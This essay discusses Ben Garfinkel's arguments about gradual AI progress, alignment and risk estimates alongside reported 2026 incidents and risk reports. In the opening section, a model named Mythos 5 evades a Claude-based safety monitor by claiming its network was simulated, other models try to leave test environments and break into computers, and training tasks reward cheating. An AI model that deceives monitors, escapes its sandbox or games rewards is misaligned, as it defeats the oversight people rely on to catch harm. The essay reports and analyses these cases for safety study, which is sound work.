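The incidents give mixed support to Garfinkel's hope that AI tools would help with checking. After the January case came to light, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, more than any human team could have read. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as severe. But Anthropic's existing monitor, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when tested on the PyPI incident, because it accepted the excuse that the network was simulated.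 It flagged about 50% when the written reasoning was removed. This is the bad case in the calculation about 50 deceptions, where one misleading story repeatedly gets past the same check.

### Did anyone change course?

Anthropic called the incidents "valuable warning shots". In response, it added the simulated exercises to its pre-release tests, built monitors that can halt a run when a model tries to leave its test environment, and repaired or removed training tasks that rewarded bad behaviour. The AI Security Institute stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

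One change to Anthropic's training methods shows trial and error at work, along with its limits. Before releasing Mythos 5, the company trained two versions, one of which practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a faint warning, but staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company reversed that choice after real break-ins and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against about 4.1 for the released model.

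In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. This is the situation in which Garfinkel would expect warnings to fail.

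Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of that assessment. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Safety that depends on limited ability is temporary, and abilities are rising fast. On this account, the warnings had arrived in time, but developers did not yet have dependable protections to rely on once the models became more capable.

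Politicians noticed too. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) is the statement METR's president gave on 30 September at a hearing about rogue AI agents. But holding a hearing is still some way from adopting a rule that changes what companies do.

Garfinkel expected people to respond to warnings because, as he argued in his written answers, nobody would normally have an incentive to build a system they knew would destroy them, so it would not be hard to get everyone to hold back. This is persuasive for a plainly lethal machine, but less so for a model that is useful, misbehaves in some tests and has a low estimated risk of causing a catastrophe. A company could recognise every warning about such a model and still decide to continue, especially if it expected its competitors to do the same.

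In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios and reported that, by November 2026, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

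## What gradual progress implies for alignment and for early safety work

In the paperclip story, a factory owner receives a machine that is already superintelligent before it has a goal. If AI worked like this, building capable systems and aligning them would be separate projects, and the world could easily finish the first before the second.

This picture assumes that giving a system its abilities and giving it its goals are separate processes, which Garfinkel calls "process orthogonality." He rejects this assumption but accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which doesn't explain how engineers would come to build a brilliant machine with terrible goals. In his 2018 talk, he pointed out that machine learning mostly runs in the opposite order to the paperclip story. Researchers first choose a goal, or some way of giving feedback, and the system then gets better at meeting it.

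### The house-cleaning robot

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot in simulation and rewards it only for reducing dust. People also want a tidy house and unbroken vases, and a robot trained only to reduce dust will presumably break some. Garfinkel wrote that the developers would notice their mistake long before the simulated robot learned to take over the world, and probably before it learned to use a door knob.

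They wouldn't sell this robot. To make one worth selling, they would need a way to teach it what people want from a clean house. Nobody can write that down as a formula, so the robot would have to learn it from people's behaviour or judgements. The same is true of an AI city planner. For products like these, alignment research is part of making the product work, so developers can't release the product until that research is done.

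This weakens the view of AGI as a deadline, in which AI becomes more capable regardless of progress on alignment and researchers must solve alignment before a certain date. Elliot suggested that the real disagreement was over how hard alignment is. Garfinkel thought it mattered more whether people who still can't make a benign house cleaner by a given year will unwittingly make something lethal instead. They might simply go without robot house cleaners, in which case alignment could be extremely hard and the risk of an accident still low.

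Garfinkel thinks goals and abilities can be separated, but he claims that most changes made in training affect both. He uses "goal" loosely, for anything it is useful to think of a system as trying to do. He grants that someone could probably put a minus sign in the code of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and get a fairly capable machine that tries to lose. Faster chips also make almost any system more capable, whatever its goal.

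Garfinkel gave a variant of his argument about aeroplane windows in a 2023 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*. In his example, someone trains a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track. Most of the journeys the train could prefer would take it past the fork, and adding a million more forks raises that proportion but doesn't make the training any harder. The example is a little too easy, though, because the trainer can watch the train at the spot where its behaviour matters, which Elliot had doubted anyone could do for a very powerful AI.

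### Wei Dai's reply, and the firms that profit

Wei Dai thought that rejecting process orthogonality could make the outlook worse. If goals and abilities come from the same process, developers may know which goals they want but only know how to build capable systems with the wrong ones. In the paperclip story, someone who worked out the right goal could at least give it to the system. Growing capability would still impose a deadline, since everyone would have to keep refusing to build systems that they knew how to build.

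Garfinkel agreed that this was possible but wasn't very worried about it. Many valuable products need something better than a hand-written goal, so he expected better methods to arrive before broadly superintelligent systems. If they didn't, he thought hardly anyone would have a reason to release such a system. He could imagine a state building one as a doomsday weapon to deter its enemies, or the technology spreading until an apocalyptic group got hold of it, but he considered both unlikely. A state would struggle to convince its rivals that the weapon worked, and its own chances of surviving would be worse than with nuclear weapons. Few people want to destroy the world, and states would have strong reasons to keep the necessary computers and engineers away from those who do.

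Both exceptions involve people who know what they are building. The harder case is a developer who uses a promising method and wrongly believes it has worked. Garfinkel's intuition was that a method based on learning human preferences would have to be really terrible to produce mass murder. He admitted that arguments about mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with a different goal from the one it was trained on, might count against this. The rest of his answer depends on people noticing the failures in time.

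Another reader objected that the house-cleaning robot is a convenient example, because its faults annoy the customer and the company has to fix them. Much of the AI that companies build is different. Recommendation systems, automated advertising and stock trading can all make more money by disregarding the interests of users or other investors, so a company may not want to fix a fault that harms someone else.

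A reader named Ofer pressed a similar point about Facebook's news feed. Garfinkel supposed that the feed was trained to lengthen each browsing session. He thought that, even with enormous computing power, this might cause addiction or polarisation but not long-term scheming, because a session is short. Ofer replied that Facebook has good reason to train the system on longer-term results. A horrible post might keep someone arguing with a troll for hours and then put them off the site for months. Training on single sessions would reward showing that post, even though Facebook would lose by it. Ofer's argument seems stronger to me, because it gives an ordinary commercial motive for removing the limit that Garfinkel found reassuring.

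Competition adds to the problem. Garfinkel said on the Hear This Idea podcast that Microsoft scared Alphabet into rushing out a chatbot by adding one to Bing, even though such systems still often made things up. He couldn't picture a company releasing a product it believed had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but he could much more easily picture one dismissing a speculative risk of 0.25%. Forty independent releases, each with a 0.25% chance of catastrophe, would carry a combined risk of nearly 10%.

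### What language models show

Language models are a good test of process orthogonality because developers build them in stages. They first train a model to predict a vast amount of text, then use examples and feedback to shape it into an assistant. In 2020, Wei Dai thought that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, looked more like a case where abilities came first and goals second. Garfinkel disagreed, writing that as far as GPT-3 had a goal, it was to produce text that would be unsurprising to find on the internet, and that the same training had given it both the goal and the skill. Turning it into a better novelist than any human would mean changing its abilities as well as its goal.

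Wei Dai's description fits the order of training quite well. A model acquires much of its knowledge before anyone makes it an assistant, and later training can push the same model in very different directions. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat, which is a modern case similar to Deep Blue with a minus sign.

But the house-cleaning robot example correctly suggested that useful products would require alignment work. A raw text predictor may answer a question with more questions of the same kind, so companies needed alignment methods to turn it into an assistant that people would pay for. They now also reward models for succeeding at tasks such as programming. This training has shaped goals and abilities together, as Garfinkel expected, but some of the goals were wrong, as Wei Dai feared. Anthropic had to repair or remove some training tasks because they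 rewarded bad behaviour.

The two trial versions of Claude Mythos 5 are harder for Garfinkel to explain. Nobody wants the robot that smashes vases, but Anthropic's staff preferred the version of Mythos 5 that did slightly worse on alignment tests, because it was more usable. Demand for good products seems to lead developers to build a helpful assistant. It gives them much less reason to fix faults that rarely trouble customers, and it can reward them for leaving them in.

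### Importance and leverage

Even if alignment needs more work than the market will supply, people may not be able to do that work usefully years in advance. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel argued that a technology can be hugely important without giving anyone much leverage over the long run. He was responding to effective altruists, who often reasoned that they should try to shape AI because it would transform the world. People have leverage only if something could go either way and the result would last and be foreseeably good or bad. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today would have had little idea what to do.

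The Neolithic Revolution, the shift from hunting and gathering to farming, is a more extreme case. It led to states and much denser populations, and probably to more disease and slavery. Some evidence suggests that people often preferred the older way of life. But as Garfinkel explained in his written answers, the world contained many communities that could neither coerce one another nor make binding promises. If farming gave a group an advantage, some group would take it up, and its neighbours would have to follow or lose influence. A ban would have had to last forever. He later told Hear This Idea that even after a 5,000-year moratorium, somebody might eventually have started planting.

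Elliot asked whether this comparison depends on AI arriving slowly, and Garfinkel agreed that it does. If progress were sudden and centralised, one political community might become much more powerful than the others, and competition would no longer determine the outcome. Whoever influenced that community's AI could influence the far future. Values might also last longer in a world run largely by machines than they have in human societies. So gradual progress leaves early safety workers with less influence, although Garfinkel finds it reassuring about accidents.

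By 2023 he had a reason to think alignment might be an exception. Almost everyone wants AI systems to do what their users intend, so good safety methods don't need a permanent treaty to keep them in use. If researchers find reliable methods before anyone releases a catastrophically unsafe system, people will adopt them out of self-interest, and safe systems can help contain the occasional unsafe one. If researchers are too late, the damage could be permanent. Either outcome would last, and the number of people working on safety might help determine which one happens. This is plausible for methods that have few drawbacks, but a method that makes a model less usable, like the training Anthropic left out of Mythos 5, won't spread so easily.

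### Which future to work on

In 2020 a reader asked Garfinkel what his doubts about the classic arguments meant for priorities. He answered that the more gradual progress is, the more important two other dangers become relative to alignment failures: instability, such as a war between great powers, and the world settling into a bad state that it can't easily leave.

Garfinkel didn't conclude that everyone should switch to working on those dangers. Alignment is partly a technical problem, which enough researchers might solve by working hard. Preventing some of the other outcomes might require international institutions far stronger than any that have ever existed. He thought it plausible that safety and governance researchers would do the most good by concentrating on something like the brain in a box, despite its low probability. This idea made him somewhat uncomfortable, for reasons he had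 not fully worked out.

A small calculation shows how it could be right. All the figures here are invented.

| | Sudden jump | Gradual progress |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of this future | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 20% | 2% |
| Share of that risk removed by early work | 5% | 1% |
| Total risk removed | 0.001 | 0.00018 |

The last row is the product of the three above it. Early work aimed at the jump removes about 5.6 times as much risk as early work aimed at gradual progress. The jump is one-ninth as likely, but catastrophe is ten times as likely if it happens, and early work aimed at it is five times as effective.

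If early work removed 1% of the risk in both futures, the totals would be nearly equal, at 0.0002 and 0.00018. If it removed only 0.5% of the risk from a jump, work on gradual progress would have the higher total. The chance of a jump could fall from 10% to about 2% before the ranking changed. The answer therefore depends heavily on how effective early work is in each future, which is the figure people know least about.

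There is good reason to doubt the 5%, and Garfinkel's discomfort with betting on the brain in a box seems reasonable. A sudden jump makes early work more valuable because later researchers have little time, but early researchers then have to prepare for a machine they have never seen. Garfinkel told Hear This Idea that *Superintelligence* put great weight on an AI rewriting its own code and immediately becoming cleverer. Machine learning systems mostly improve through long training with large amounts of data and computing power. People who had spent years preparing for the first kind of machine might have found much of their work hard to use on the second.

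### Garfinkel's changing estimates

Garfinkel estimated the risk at 0.1% to 1% in 2020. This matches what one reader of his written answers recalled him saying on the 80,000 Hours podcast: his estimate had dropped by an order of magnitude, presumably from between 1% and 10%. Another reader, who kept a database of such estimates, said Garfinkel's was the second lowest they had seen.

Garfinkel later reviewed a report by Joe Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, as did Thorstad. Carlsmith split the route to catastrophe into steps and multiplied their probabilities to get a roughly 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later, he raised this estimate to more than 10%.

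By the 2023 interview, Garfinkel's own estimate of the risk had gone back up to the "low to mid single digits" for this century. He was still sceptical of the "brain in a box" scenario, and said in the same interview that a radical jump in capabilities was something to doubt from the start. He thought the arguments for a high risk still had gaps, and that closer study would probably make people less worried. But he allowed perhaps a 10% chance that filling in the gaps would show the arguments to be very strong. If the risk were, for example, 30% in that case and negligible otherwise, the overall estimate would be 3%. Such an estimate mostly reflects uncertainty about which arguments are right, and Garfinkel said that anyone's estimate should be easy to shift.

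His advice changed much less than his risk estimates. In 2018 he warned effective altruists about "justification drift", in which a community stays interested in AI while its reasons keep changing. He saw this as a possible sign of motivated reasoning. His own case fits the pattern a little, since he recommended work on AI safety both when he thought the risk was well under 1% and when he thought it was several times higher. He does have a consistent defence, which is that a small risk can deserve a lot of attention if few people are working on it and they have some chance of reducing it.

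The first of those conditions has changed most. Anthropic, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute did not exist when Garfinkel put the field at fewer than a hundred people in 2018. Growth was uneven, and in 2023 he still described some of the supposed subfields of AI governance as "kind of like five people". One more researcher presumably adds less to a larger field, but also has better material to work with, because researchers can now test their ideas on AI systems that have already broken into other people's computers. Garfinkel recalled that in 2016 people interested in advanced AI either speculated without much detail or looked at things like Facebook's recommendation algorithms, and he didn't think either approach had been very productive.
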